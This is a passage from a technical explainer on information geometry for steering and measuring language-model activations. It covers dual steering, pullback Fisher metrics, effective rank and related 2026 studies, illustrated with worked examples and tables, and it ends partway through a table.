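P₀(y)^(1−t) · P₁(y)^t

so a token needs a reasonable probability at both ends to do well in the middle. Along the dual line, the average token vector moves at a constant rate from one end to the other. Suppose one prompt makes "Paris" likely and another makes "Berlin" likely, while "the" is possible after both:

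| | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.800 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Second prompt | 0.010 | 0.800 | 0.190 |
| Midpoint of the primal line | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.515 |
| Midpoint of the dual line | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.190 |
| Midpoint of the shortest path | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.278 |

The primal midpoint favours what the two predictions share, and the dual midpoint pools them. Park and colleagues compare the primal midpoint to AND and the dual midpoint to OR. They saw the same pattern in real models. The primal midpoint between a "Paris" context and a "Berlin" context raised the probability of words like "the" and "called". In an image model, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did.

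Information geometers call both lines geodesics, but the shortest path under the Fisher metric (the last row of the table) is generally different from both. So the metric alone doesn't determine which path to take. Each point on the dual line minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences from the two end predictions to itself, and each point on the primal line does the same with the divergences reversed.

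Park and colleagues describe the dual line as a linear mixture of the two predictions. This is exact in the table, but Mishra and colleagues point out that it isn't exact in general. Suppose activations have only one dimension, and three tokens have the vectors −1, 0 and 1. At h = −3 the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and at h = 3 they are reversed. An even mixture would give the middle token 0.047. But the dual midpoint is the softmax prediction with the same average token vector as that mixture, 0, and it gives every token 1/3. When tokens outnumber dimensions by more than one, different sets of probabilities can have the same average token vector. Gemma-3-4B, the language model in their experiments, has about a hundred times as many tokens as dimensions.

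### Adding a probe to an activation

The first section explained that a probe's weights w form a covector, and that turning them into a direction requires a metric. The two sets of coordinates make this more concrete. The score wᵀh pairs w with an activation, just as hᵀγ pairs an activation with a token vector, so w belongs with the token vectors and their averages. Park and colleagues conclude that we should add it to φ(h) and not to h:

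φ(h_t) = φ(h₀) + t·w

They call this dual steering, and they call the usual h₀ + t·w Euclidean steering. The two coincide if A(h) is ½hᵀh, because then φ(h) = h. *Statistical exponential families* (2009) identifies this as the case where Bregman geometry reduces to Euclidean geometry. The log-normaliser of a softmax never has this form.

For a very small step, dual steering moves the activation along G(h)⁻¹w. This is the earlier formula v = G⁻¹w, with G set to the Fisher metric at the current activation h.

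The objection applies to adding a probe's weights, but not to adding a difference between average activations, which is already a vector. The two can be very different. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes in two language models. It converts each probe's weights into a direction by multiplying them by the covariance of the activations. This is G⁻¹w, with the whitened metric from the second section as G. The converted direction had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of averages, but its median cosine with the original weights was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

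The 0.99 is nearly guaranteed mathematically, because the match would be exact for a probe fitted by least squares. The low cosines are more informative, although they depend on the choice of coordinates, as all cosines do. The weights also varied more with the training data than the difference of averages did. Between the two least similar of five versions of a probe, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of averages.

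*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter, which is good for reading a concept. It calls the difference of averages a pattern, which is how activations move when the concept changes. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter to the pattern. So there are at least two ways to repair an added probe, taking the metric either from the spread of the activations or from the model's output.

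### What dual steering guarantees

Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father" (0.60), "friend" (0.39) or "mother" (0.01), and the token vectors are again perpendicular. A probe for male to female has the weights (−1, 0, 1) on these three tokens. Dual steering adds a multiple of this to the probabilities, which takes probability from "father" and gives it to "mother". Euclidean steering adds it to the scores, and the softmax then rescales everything:

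| Share of "mother" within the pair | "friend" after Euclidean steering | "friend" after dual steering |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (start) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Halfway through, Euclidean steering has nearly doubled the probability of "friend", a word unrelated to gender. As with "the" between Paris and Berlin, this happens because Euclidean steering follows a primal line, and predictions of "father" and "mother" have "friend" in common.

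Park and colleagues prove a general version of this. The theorem has two parts:

1. Among all activations with a given probe score wᵀh = c, consider the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original, KL(P_h₀ ‖ P_h). If it exists, dual steering reaches it.
2. Under two further premises, the same activation also has the smallest off-target change.

The first part follows from the gradient of the KL divergence. As a function of h, the divergence is A(h) − φ(h₀)ᵀh plus a constant, so its gradient is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be orthogonal to every step that keeps the probe score fixed. It must therefore be a multiple of w, which gives φ(h) = φ(h₀) + t·w. This holds for any w, even if it is a poor probe.

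The second part needs the probe to be right everywhere. For every activation, the probability of the target concept must be exactly 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = wᵀh + b. It also needs the prediction to factorise, both at the start and at every activation with the target score. This means that the model could choose the next word in two independent steps, first choosing between "parent", "sibling", "friend" and so on, and then choosing the gender if the word has one. The KL divergence then splits into two terms:

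KL(P_h₀ ‖ P_h) = m · KL(gender before ‖ gender after) + KL(the rest before ‖ the rest after)

Here m is the total probability that the original prediction assigns to all gendered pairs. Fixing the probe score fixes the first term, so minimising the total also minimises the second term, the off-target change, though not necessarily to zero.

These premises are very strong. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prediction factorises only if every pair has the same odds. If "father" is 60 times as likely as "mother", then "brother" must be 60 times as likely as "sister". The paper also shows that the odds can match at one activation and differ at all the others along a path. The theorem requires them to match at every activation with the target score, which is possible only if the difference between the token vectors within each pair, such as "mother" minus "father" or "sister"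 minus "brother", is the same vector. The first premise then forces w to be that vector too. This is the first reading of the linear representation hypothesis from the first section, in a form that no real model satisfies exactly.

Even when the premises fail, the first part of the theorem holds, so dual steering still changes the whole prediction as little as possible for a given probe score. But some other activation with that score might have a smaller off-target change.

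### Why the algorithm needs regularising

Park and colleagues take many small steps, each of which solves G(h)v = w for the direction v. Adding t·w to the average token vector and looking up the matching activation can fail, because an average of token vectors always lies in the region between them and t·w can lead out of it. In the example above, "father" has a probability of only 0.60, so at most 0.60 can move from it to other tokens.

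This can also fail when a prediction is concentrated on a few tokens, because G is then nearly zero in most directions. Suppose "mother" has a probability of one in a billion. Raising it to 0.001 requires adding about 14 to its score, because e¹⁴ is roughly a million. But a step based on G is calculated as if the probability kept rising at its current rate, so it would add a million to the score.

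The algorithm deals with this by adding a small constant α to the diagonal of G:

1. Compute G at the current activation h.
2. Solve (G + αI)v = w.
3. Move h a fixed Euclidean distance along v, and repeat.

Park and colleagues use α = 0.005. If w points along an axis of G where the variance is 0.09, the second step multiplies it by 1/0.095, or about 10.5. If the variance is zero, the step multiplies w by 1/0.005, or 200, instead of dividing by zero. To save computation, they estimate G from the 20,000 most likely tokens out of about 262,000, which makes almost no difference.

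If the variances are all much smaller than α, v is nearly parallel to w, and the algorithm takes an ordinary Euclidean step. The method is therefore closer to Euclidean steering when the model is confident, and closer to true dual steering once tokens for the target concept have gained some probability. Park and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where the average token vector moved slightly off the direction of w at first, then followed it more closely, and diverged again as the path neared the edge of the possible region.

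The repair makes the path depend on the choice of coordinates again, because the identity matrix in G + αI is the Euclidean metric. The dependence is weaker than in Euclidean steering, but it is still a drawback, and they don't discuss it.

### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the final activations of Gemma-3-4B, using text from the web. The concepts included changing a verb from its base form to the third person ("run" to "runs"), the -ing form or the past tense, and changing English words to French. They had over 300 pairs of tokens. They used only contexts where the model's three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

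They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Its softmax runs over a collection of images, so images take the place of tokens. The concepts were colours and shapes in artificial pictures, and objects such as cats and dogs in photographs.

They obtained w for each concept in two ways. The primal mean difference is the usual difference between average activations, and the dual mean difference does the same calculation with the average token vectors φ(h) instead of the activations. Both separated the two sides well on new examples. They then steered along each w with both steering methods and compared the results at equal probabilities of the target concept.

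They used three measures of off-target change. The numbers in the last two columns are for the "father" example at the 50% mark:

| Measure | Ideal | Euclidean | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of all pairs | stays the same (0.61) | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Change in the ranking of off-target outcomes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

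The off-target distribution combines "father" and "mother" into one outcome, "parent". The third measure weights the change in each outcome's 1/rank by the outcome's original probability. In the example, "parent" falls from first place to second and "friend" rises from second to first, so 1/rank changes by 0.5 for both.

In the main results, which use the dual mean difference, dual steering did better than Euclidean steering on all three measures for English to French in Gemma, and for yellow to green and carrot to broccoli in MetaCLIP-2. For a Gemma prompt ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering gave much of it to the word "to" along the way. In the change from cat to dog, Euclidean steering ranked a picture of both animals first, although that picture's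 probability should not have changed. Dual steering moved probability from a picture of a cat with a bicycle to one of a dog with a bicycle.

I think this is good evidence that leakage occurs in real models and that the Fisher metric reduces it, even where the theorem's premises don't hold. It is weaker evidence that dual steering is a better way to control a model. The algorithm is designed to keep the KL divergence small, so we should expect a low off-target KL. The experiments also measure only next-output probabilities, not the quality of longer texts.

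### Where Euclidean steering does well

Park and colleagues found that Euclidean steering with the primal mean difference kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant for several concepts, and that its off-target KL was also low. They still prefer dual steering in these cases because Euclidean steering could change the ranking of off-target outcomes a lot. The paper is more qualified than their summary for the 2026 ICML conference, where they write that dual steering consistently outperforms standard approaches.

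The covector objection doesn't apply to steering vectors made this way, which is how researchers usually make them. If anything, dual steering makes the opposite mistake here, because it adds a difference of activations to an average of token vectors. Treating that difference as a probe requires taking Euclidean dot products with it. The main results use the dual mean difference, which is a covector, so the objection fully applies to Euclidean steering there.

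Park and colleagues explain the exception with the reverse KL divergence, which primal lines minimise. It splits into the same two terms as before, except that the gender term is multiplied by the probability of the pairs after steering. Euclidean steering can therefore reduce the divergence by moving probability out of the pairs, which is the leakage to "friend". If the total probability of the pairs stays constant, it cannot reduce the divergence this way, and Euclidean steering also minimises an off-target KL.

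This can happen if the pairs have almost all the probability from the start. If "father" began at 0.98 and the other two words at 0.01 each, Euclidean steering to the 50% mark would raise "friend" only to 0.05. The contexts chosen for the Gemma tests favour such cases, so leakage could be worse in ordinary text, where the model often spreads its probability over many unrelated words.

They also tested the assumption that the probe is accurate everywhere and found that it doesn't hold. At the same probe score, activations produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural activations did. The probe is trained on natural activations, and steering moves activations away from those, so a fixed score no longer guarantees a fixed probability. A better metric can't correct this error because it comes from the probe.

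The exact theory also covers only the last activation, where steering is least useful. A change there affects only the prediction of one token, and anyone who can make it could instead edit the probabilities directly, by moving 0.30 from "father" to "mother". Researchers usually steer in the middle of the network, where an edit can influence everything the later layers compute. Both Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues point out this gap. At an earlier layer, how much a step changes the predictions also depends on what the remaining layers do to it, so the covariance of the token vectors isn't enough to measure the change.

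## Carrying the output's metric back to earlier layers

To measure a step at an earlier layer, we can follow it to the end of the network and measure it there. Let h be an activation in the middle of the network, and let f(h) be the last activation, which the remaining layers compute from it. If J is the Jacobian of f at h, a small step δ at the earlier layer moves the last activation by about Jδ. We already have a ruler for steps there, the Fisher metric of the softmax, which we now call H. Putting Jδ into its formula gives

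KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. It gives a small step at the earlier layer the same length as the change it causes in the prediction.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with J = diag(3, 0.1) and H = I, so that G = diag(9, 0.01). The steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have Euclidean length 1. Under G their lengths are 3 and 0.1, so their squared lengths differ by a factor of 900.

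Now multiply the second coordinate by 100 and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The step (0, 1) becomes (0, 100), so its Euclidean length grows from 1 to 100. But J becomes diag(3, 0.001), and the step's pullback length is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, as before. In general, replacing h with Dh changes J to JD⁻¹ and G to D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹, and the two changes cancel:

(Dδ)ᵀ(D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹)(Dδ) = δᵀGδ

Whitening has the same advantage, but it needs a sample of activations. The pullback needs only the network and the current input, and it varies with the input because J and H do.

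### The link to the training loss

Wang and colleagues point out that G is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which some training algorithms use in place of the loss's second derivative. For a correct token y, the loss is −log P(y), and its second derivative with respect to h has two parts:

JᵀHJ + Σ (p_a − y_a) ∇²z_a

The sum runs over all tokens a, where p_a is the token's predicted probability, y_a is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and ∇²z_a is the second derivative of the token's score. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term.

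Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, prove that the second part is at most a constant times √(2ε), where ε is the loss. G is therefore close to the true second derivative when the model predicts well. If the target is the model's own original prediction, every p_a equals its target, so the second part is zero and G is exactly the second derivative of the KL divergence from that prediction.

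Mudarisov and colleagues checked this by making random changes to activations. Once the changes were large enough to measure, ½δᵀGδ predicted the KL divergence well. G measures how much a prediction changes but not whether it gets better or worse, so ½δᵀGδ was much less accurate at predicting the change in training loss, which depended mostly on the loss's slope.

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to earlier work on generative models by Tosi and colleagues in 2014 and by Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg in 2018. Those models include a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. Under the metric JᵀJ, the shortest path between two such lists passes through realistic images, whereas a straight line may not. In 2022, Arvanitidis and colleagues used the Fisher metric to extend the method to decoders that output probability distributions.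 Language models differ from a decoder that maps a few dimensions to many, where most steps change the image, in that their later layers map many dimensions to a single prediction and many steps hardly change it.

### A cheaper substitute

Computing J takes effort, so it's tempting to leave it out. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, measures steps at every layer with

G = UᵀU

and calls this a pullback metric. U is the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the token vectors γ. The squared length of δ is then the sum of (γᵀδ)² over the vocabulary, which is the sum of the squared score changes we would get by adding δ to the last activation.

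This formula treats a step at layer 5 as if it reached the end of the network unchanged. In the example above, with U = I, both steps would have length 1, although one affects the output 30 times as much as the other. The formula also gives every token's score equal weight, whatever the model is predicting. Raising every score by 1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but with 100,000 tokens the formula assigns this change a length of √100,000, or about 316.

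Since UᵀU is the same at every activation, the geometry is flat. Apart from centring and a constant factor, UᵀU is the covariance of the token vectors, so it is nearly the metric behind the causal inner product. Manson writes that the measurements don't depend on the choice of coordinates, but this is true only if U changes along with the activations, which doesn't happen when we rescale an earlier layer alone.

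In one experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues compromise by applying the final normalisation and U directly to an intermediate activation, then weighting the tokens by their probabilities.

| Metric | Includes the remaining layers | Weights tokens by probability |
|---|---|---|
| UᵀU | no | no |
| Compromise | only the final normalisation | yes |
| JᵀJ | yes | no |
| JᵀHJ | yes | yes |

They trained compressed models to imitate the originals, penalising errors in an activation by their length under the compromise metric. The penalty helped in 10 of 14 comparisons with one training loss. It helped in 8 of 14 with another, but made the average result worse. These results concern the compromise, so they are only indirect evidence about the full pullback.

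### Computing without the full matrix

For one token position in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, G has about 17 million entries, and finding J exactly takes thousands of passes through the remaining layers. For 512 positions at once, G would have over four trillion entries. Researchers therefore avoid building G and compute only its product with a given vector v.

Suppose the two outputs in the example are the scores of two equally likely tokens, and v = (1, 1). The calculation has three steps:

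1. Push v forward through the layers to get the change in each score, Jv = (3, 0.1).
2. Subtract the average change, 1.55, and multiply by the probabilities, which gives (0.725, −0.725).
3. Push the result backward through the layers, multiplying by Jᵀ, which gives Gv = (2.175, −0.0725).

Neural network training software can already perform both the forward and the backward step. To find only the length of v, we can stop after the forward step, because the squared length is the variance of the score changes. Here that variance is 1.45², or about 2.10.

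For models with 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues approximate the forward step by moving h slightly forward and backward along v and comparing the outputs, keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens. With 140 of these matrix-vector products, they recover the 50 directions to which the output is most sensitive. Mudarisov and colleagues report that their measurements on 32 texts of 512 tokens took about 0.8 GPU-hours for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 GPU-hours for one with 9 billion.

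### How uneven the metric is

The eigenvalues of G are the squared lengths of unit steps along its principal axes. If they were all equal, G would be a multiple of the identity and Euclidean distance would be right up to a constant. One way to count the directions that matter is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ are the eigenvalues of G, equals the number of dimensions d when all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when only one is above zero. For G = diag(9, 0.01) it is 1.002. Mudarisov and colleagues estimate it without computing the eigenvalues. They draw random vectors ξ whose entries are 1 or −1, then average ξᵀGξ to estimate Σλ and average ‖Gξ‖² to estimate Σλ².

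Wang and colleagues use a similar measure of effective rank, based on entropy. They computed it exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions:

| Layer | Effective rank | Share of dimensions | Deviation from a multiple of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 29 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 117 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131 | 17.1% | 98.0% |

The last column seems to show that the Euclidean metric is almost completely wrong, but it mostly repeats that the effective rank is low. To compute it, Wang and colleagues find the multiple cI closest to G and divide the size of the difference by the size of G, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the result is always

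√(1 − PR/d)

A metric that gave equal weight to a tenth of the directions and none to the rest would have a deviation of √0.9, or 95%. Any metric with a participation ratio below about 6% of d has a deviation above 97%. The formula also hides large differences, since participation ratios of 6 and 34 out of 768 give 99.6% and 97.8%. (Cavanagh and colleagues describe the 97% as a spectral norm, which counts only the largest discrepancy. In that norm the deviation could never exceed 50%, because we can set c halfway between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.)

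We also can't tell from the deviation whether G varies from one activation to the next. A fixed matrix with a few dominant directions would have the same deviation everywhere, and its geometry would still be flat.

For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues report effective ranks of only 3 to 6 out of 4,096. These figures are less certain because the calculation kept just 50 directions. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the largest eigenvalue kept was typically about 4,000 times the smallest. If the 4,046 discarded eigenvalues were nearly as large as the smallest one kept, they would add up to about as much as the largest. The choice of prompts also tends to lower the rank, because H is a covariance over likely tokens and Wang and colleagues chose prompts where the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of at least 70%.

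Mudarisov and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using ordinary text. They compared changes of equal size along the leading directions of G and at right angles to them. At almost every layer, changes along the leading directions affected the prediction orders of magnitude more. Some gap was inevitable because they had picked those directions for their sensitivity, but that didn't guarantee such a large one.

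In both studies the effective rank tends to be lower in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues relate the metrics of neighbouring layers by

G_ℓ = AᵀG_{ℓ+1}A

where A is the Jacobian of the single layer between them. Suppose each layer stretches one direction twice as much as another, and always the same one. The ratio of their squared lengths then grows fourfold per layer and reaches 65,536 after eight layers. This is a worst case, because one layer can also undo another's stretching. The studies differ on a related measure. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the gap in sensitivity usually widened towards the later layers, while Wang and colleagues found the largest ratios between eigenvalues in the early ones. These ratios depend heavily on the least sensitive directions, so the two findings may be compatible.

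All these figures depend on the choice of coordinates, even though lengths under G do not, because eigenvalues measure G relative to the Euclidean metric. Rescaling the two axes of the example by 3 and 0.1 turns G = diag(9, 0.01) into the identity, with an effective rank of 2. This is less of a problem in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where only the rotation and overall scale of the coordinates are arbitrary, and neither affects the effective rank. It would still help to compare G with the spread of the activations, because a very sensitive direction matters little in practice if activations hardly ever vary along it.

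### Null directions

Some steps have zero length under the pulled-back Fisher metric. With two equally likely tokens and J = diag(3, 0.1), the step (1, 30) has a Euclidean length of about 30, but it raises both scores by 3, so the probabilities stay the same. Mudarisov and colleagues call such directions prediction-null.

The pulled-back metric always has many null directions when every token position is counted. Cavanagh and colleagues work with the embeddings of a whole message, the vectors that enter the first layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, a nine-token message has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 coordinates. The next token depends on only 1,024 numbers at the last position, so at least 8,192 directions must be null.

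At a single position, exact null directions are much rarer. Normalisation inside a layer discards some directions, but Wang and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries them past the layer unchanged. Most of the directions researchers find there are only nearly null, and how close they are to null again depends on the Euclidean metric.

A null direction may still matter, for three reasons. First, G describes only small steps. If a score equals x² and x is 0, a tiny change in x has no effect to first order, but increasing x to 2 raises the score by 4.

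Another is that G usually describes the prediction of one token. Suppose a story introduces a character's name and the model won't need it for another 50 tokens. Changing the activations that carry the name might leave the next word alone and still change the later one. We could cover several predictions by adding their metrics:

G = G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + …

A step has length zero under the sum only if it has length zero under every term. Cavanagh and colleagues measured only the first token of the model's reply and left later tokens to future work.

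Finally, a direction can be null for one prompt and important for another, as the gender direction probably is. Mudarisov and colleagues suggest averaging G over many texts and positions. The averaged metric captures more of the directions that matter, but it no longer describes any particular prediction.

### The regulariser brings back a Euclidean choice

Near-null directions cause problems whenever we need the inverse of G, for example to turn a probe into a direction to move in. If G = diag(9, 0.01) and the probe's weights at this layer are (1, 1), then G⁻¹w = (0.11, 100). Almost the whole step is along the axis where G is smallest, and it is far too large for G to remain accurate.

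The usual fix is again to replace G with G + αI. Wang and colleagues set α to the median of G's positive eigenvalues, which is 4.505 here. The resulting step, (0.074, 0.221), is much smaller than before but also points in a very different direction.

As in dual steering, the result depends on the coordinates. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, recompute everything and convert the answer back, we get

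| Method | Original coordinates | Second coordinate multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| G⁻¹w | (0.11, 100) | (0.11, 100) |
| (G + αI)⁻¹w | (0.074, 0.221) | (0.074, 0.002) |

Tying α to the eigenvalues solves part of the problem. If we multiply all activations by 10, G and α both shrink by a factor of 100, so the regularised direction stays the same. With a fixed α, it would change. If we rotate the activations, the direction rotates with them. The regularised direction is therefore well defined in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where scale and rotation are the only free choices of coordinates.

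Even there, the identity matrix strongly affects the answer. Half of the positive eigenvalues are below the median by definition, so αI outweighs G in the corresponding directions. In those directions, the method's behavior reflects the assumption that Euclidean length is a sensible default more than it reflects the network's output.

An alternative would be G + αΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Σ⁻¹ changes with the coordinates in the same way as G, so with a fixed α the answer would not depend on the choice of coordinates. The added term would discourage steps that are large compared with the spread of the activations, but the result would depend on the texts used to estimate Σ.

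### Distances between activations that are far apart

G measures small steps. To compare two activations that are far apart, we have to decide where to evaluate it. If δ is the difference between them, there are four options:

- **One endpoint:** use the length of δ under G at the starting point.
- **Both endpoints:** average the lengths of δ under G at the two ends.
- **Straight path:** add up the lengths of short steps along the line between them, recomputing G for each.
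- **Geodesic:** search for the path with the smallest total length.

The options can differ a lot even in one dimension. Suppose the activation is a single number h, and the model chooses between two tokens with scores h and 0. If p is the first token's probability, then G = p(1 − p).

| Change in h | Change in p | G at the start | G at the end | Average | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
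| 0 to 4 | 50% to 98% | 2.00 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| −4 to 4 | 2% to 98% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.60 |

In the first row, the one-endpoint distance is almost four times as large from one end as from the other. In the second row, the model is confident at both ends, so the one-endpoint distance is short from either end, but the path between them passes through 50%, where G is 14 times as large.

In one dimension, the straight path is also the geodesic. In more dimensions, the geodesic may bend around sensitive regions, and finding it takes a lot of computation. The geodesic may also pass through activations that the network never produces.

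### Predicting the effect of rewording a prompt

Cavanagh and colleagues compared the first three options on short messages to a bank's chatbot. They made 50 versions of each of 200 messages by replacing one token with a similar one, which gave 10,200 prompts per model including the originals. For every pair of versions of the same message, they measured the distance between the input embeddings and the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions, averaged over both directions.

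They then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pullback, one endpoint | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pullback, both endpoints | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Pullback, straight path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

One of the messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3 answer in French, the largest change of all 50 versions. This edit ranked second by straight-path distance and 32nd by Euclidean distance.

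Euclidean distance had little chance of doing well in this test, because replacing one token with a close neighbour moves the prompt by nearly the same distance each time. In Qwen3 the distances typically varied by only 15% around their average. Euclidean distance would probably have done better in a test with both small and large edits.

Most of the improvement comes from the Jacobian and the sum along the path, not from the Fisher metric. With a Euclidean metric on the output probabilities, the straight-path correlations were still 0.81 and 0.86. When Cavanagh and colleagues measured the change in the last activation instead of the KL divergence, the straight-path distance with a Euclidean output metric did best. The best output metric was generally the one that matched the quantity being predicted.

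Unlike the effective ranks, the experiment gives evidence that G varies. In GPT-2, the same step was typically about four times as long near the middle of the path as at the ends, and in Qwen3 it was about 1.6 times as long. If G were fixed, the step would have the same length all along the path. However, the points in the middle are mixtures of two tokens' embeddings, and such mixtures never occurred in training, so the models may be unusually sensitive there.

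The correlation of 0.84 is less impressive than it seems, because the method is partly circular. The pullback length of the straight path is the length of the route that the model's prediction takes as the input moves along that path. This route can't be shorter than the direct Fisher distance between the first and last predictions, which is closely related to their KL divergence. The straight-path distance is therefore this direct distance plus any length added by detours. The high correlation shows that detours don't change the ranking much, which we couldn't have known in advance, but it doesn't show that the metric can predict the effect of an edit before we run the model on it.

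Cavanagh and colleagues concede that running the model once on each prompt gives the exact answer with less computation. They see the straight-path result as a check on the geometry and favor the one-endpoint distance for practical predictions, since it doesn't require running the edited prompt.

They tested this by evaluating G only at the original message and using it to rank that message's 50 edits. In GPT-2 the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. In Qwen3 it was 0.22, barely better than the 0.21 for Euclidean distance. Replacing a whole token is probably too large a step for the metric at the original message to stay accurate. When they evaluated G at the edited message, the correlation in Qwen3 rose to 0.61, but this requires running the model on the edited message.

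These distances are also between input embeddings, while interpretability researchers mostly compare and change activations in the middle layers. The one-endpoint distance might work better for smaller changes in those layers, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Using the metric to choose what to remove

A less circular test is to use the metric to make a decision and see whether the results improve. Mudarisov and colleagues scored each token by summing G's diagonal entries for that token's activation. The score measures how sensitive the final prediction is to that token and is zero for tokens that can't influence the prediction. They then skipped updates to the lowest-scoring tokens.

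Skipping tokens according to the Fisher-weighted score did much less damage than skipping random tokens, and slightly less than choosing tokens by how much attention they receive. It was only modestly better than using the same score without the Fisher weighting, which again suggests that most of the benefit comes from the Jacobian.

Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, ran similar tests on image models, whose tokens are patches of the image. They use the metric JᵀJ and add a small multiple of the identity when they need an inverse. They found that the number of important directions depends on the output, so pullback metrics are not low rank in general. The effective rank was 9 when the output was nine numbers describing the camera, and 282 when it was a detailed depth map. It was 270 for the vector that DINOv2 uses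 to summarise an image, and the top 20 directions accounted for only 33% of the total sensitivity.

Bond and colleagues trained a small network to predict how much each patch contributes to the most sensitive directions, and removed the patches with the lowest scores. They compared this with ToMe, a method based on cosine similarity, and with random choice. For a model that estimates depth, the added error (multiplied by 100) was

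| Patches removed | Random | Cosine similarity | Pullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 4.29 | 4.88 |
| 20% | 3.19 | 3.50 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 3.29 | 4.09 | 3.08 |

The pullback metric did worse than cosine similarity when few patches were removed and better when 20% or more were removed. At 50%, its error was 25% lower than cosine similarity's but only 6% lower than random choice's, so part of its advantage over cosine similarity comes from cosine similarity doing worse than random choice. Removing patches in two stages worked better and beat cosine similarity at every ratio on a second dataset.

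The DINOv2 experiment merged patches instead of deleting them, and the pullback metric preserved the model's summary vector best at every ratio, often by a wide margin. But the model's image classification accuracy stayed between 66% and 68% with every method, so preserving the vector more exactly made little practical difference.

### A task where Fisher similarity fails

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, published by the company Goodfire, reports a clear negative result, though it concerns parts of a network's weights rather than distances between activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into many simple components, and researchers then group the components that work together as one mechanism. Mayner used 20 small networks with known mechanisms to compare ten ways of judging which components belong together.

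Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity, the cosine between components' effects on the output, would do best. It scored −0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, while coactivation, which groups components that matter for the same inputs, scored 0.99. Coactivation also did best on a language model with 67 million parameters, where Mayner measured how much worse the predictions got when only some of the groups were active.

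Fisher similarity did better only on 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation carried no information. It scored 0.36 there, while coactivation was at chance.

Fisher similarity can fail when two components affect the output in the same way but respond to different inputs. When Mayner constructed such cases, with components that were active independently of each other, coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher similarity. Distances between activations can have the same problem. "Two plus two equals" and "The number of seasons in a year is" both lead to "four", so a distance based only on the next token would put their last activations close together, even though the model used different knowledge for each.

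## Choosing a steering direction with the pullback metric

Many vectors would make a model prefer "runs" to "run" when added to its activations. The pullback metric measures how much a small step changes the prediction, so we can use it to find the vector that produces this preference while changing the prediction least overall.

### The cheapest step

Suppose a probe with weights w reads the concept from the last activation. A small step δ at an earlier layer changes the probe's score by wᵀJδ, so the gradient of the score at that layer is

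q = Jᵀw

We want to raise the score by a fixed amount ρ at the lowest KL divergence:

minimise ½ δᵀGδ, subject to qᵀδ = ρ

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must be a multiple of q. Otherwise we could adjust δ in a way that lowers the cost and leaves the score unchanged. Solving Gδ = νq, and choosing the number ν to meet the constraint, gives

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

at a cost of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q). Wang and colleagues base their steering method, FishBack, on this result. It is the earlier formula v = G⁻¹w with the pullback Fisher metric as G, and at the last layer it is a small step of dual steering. If G = I, the step points along q itself.

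Take G = diag(100, 1) and ρ = 1:

| q | Euclidean step | Cost | Length | Corrected step | Cost | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
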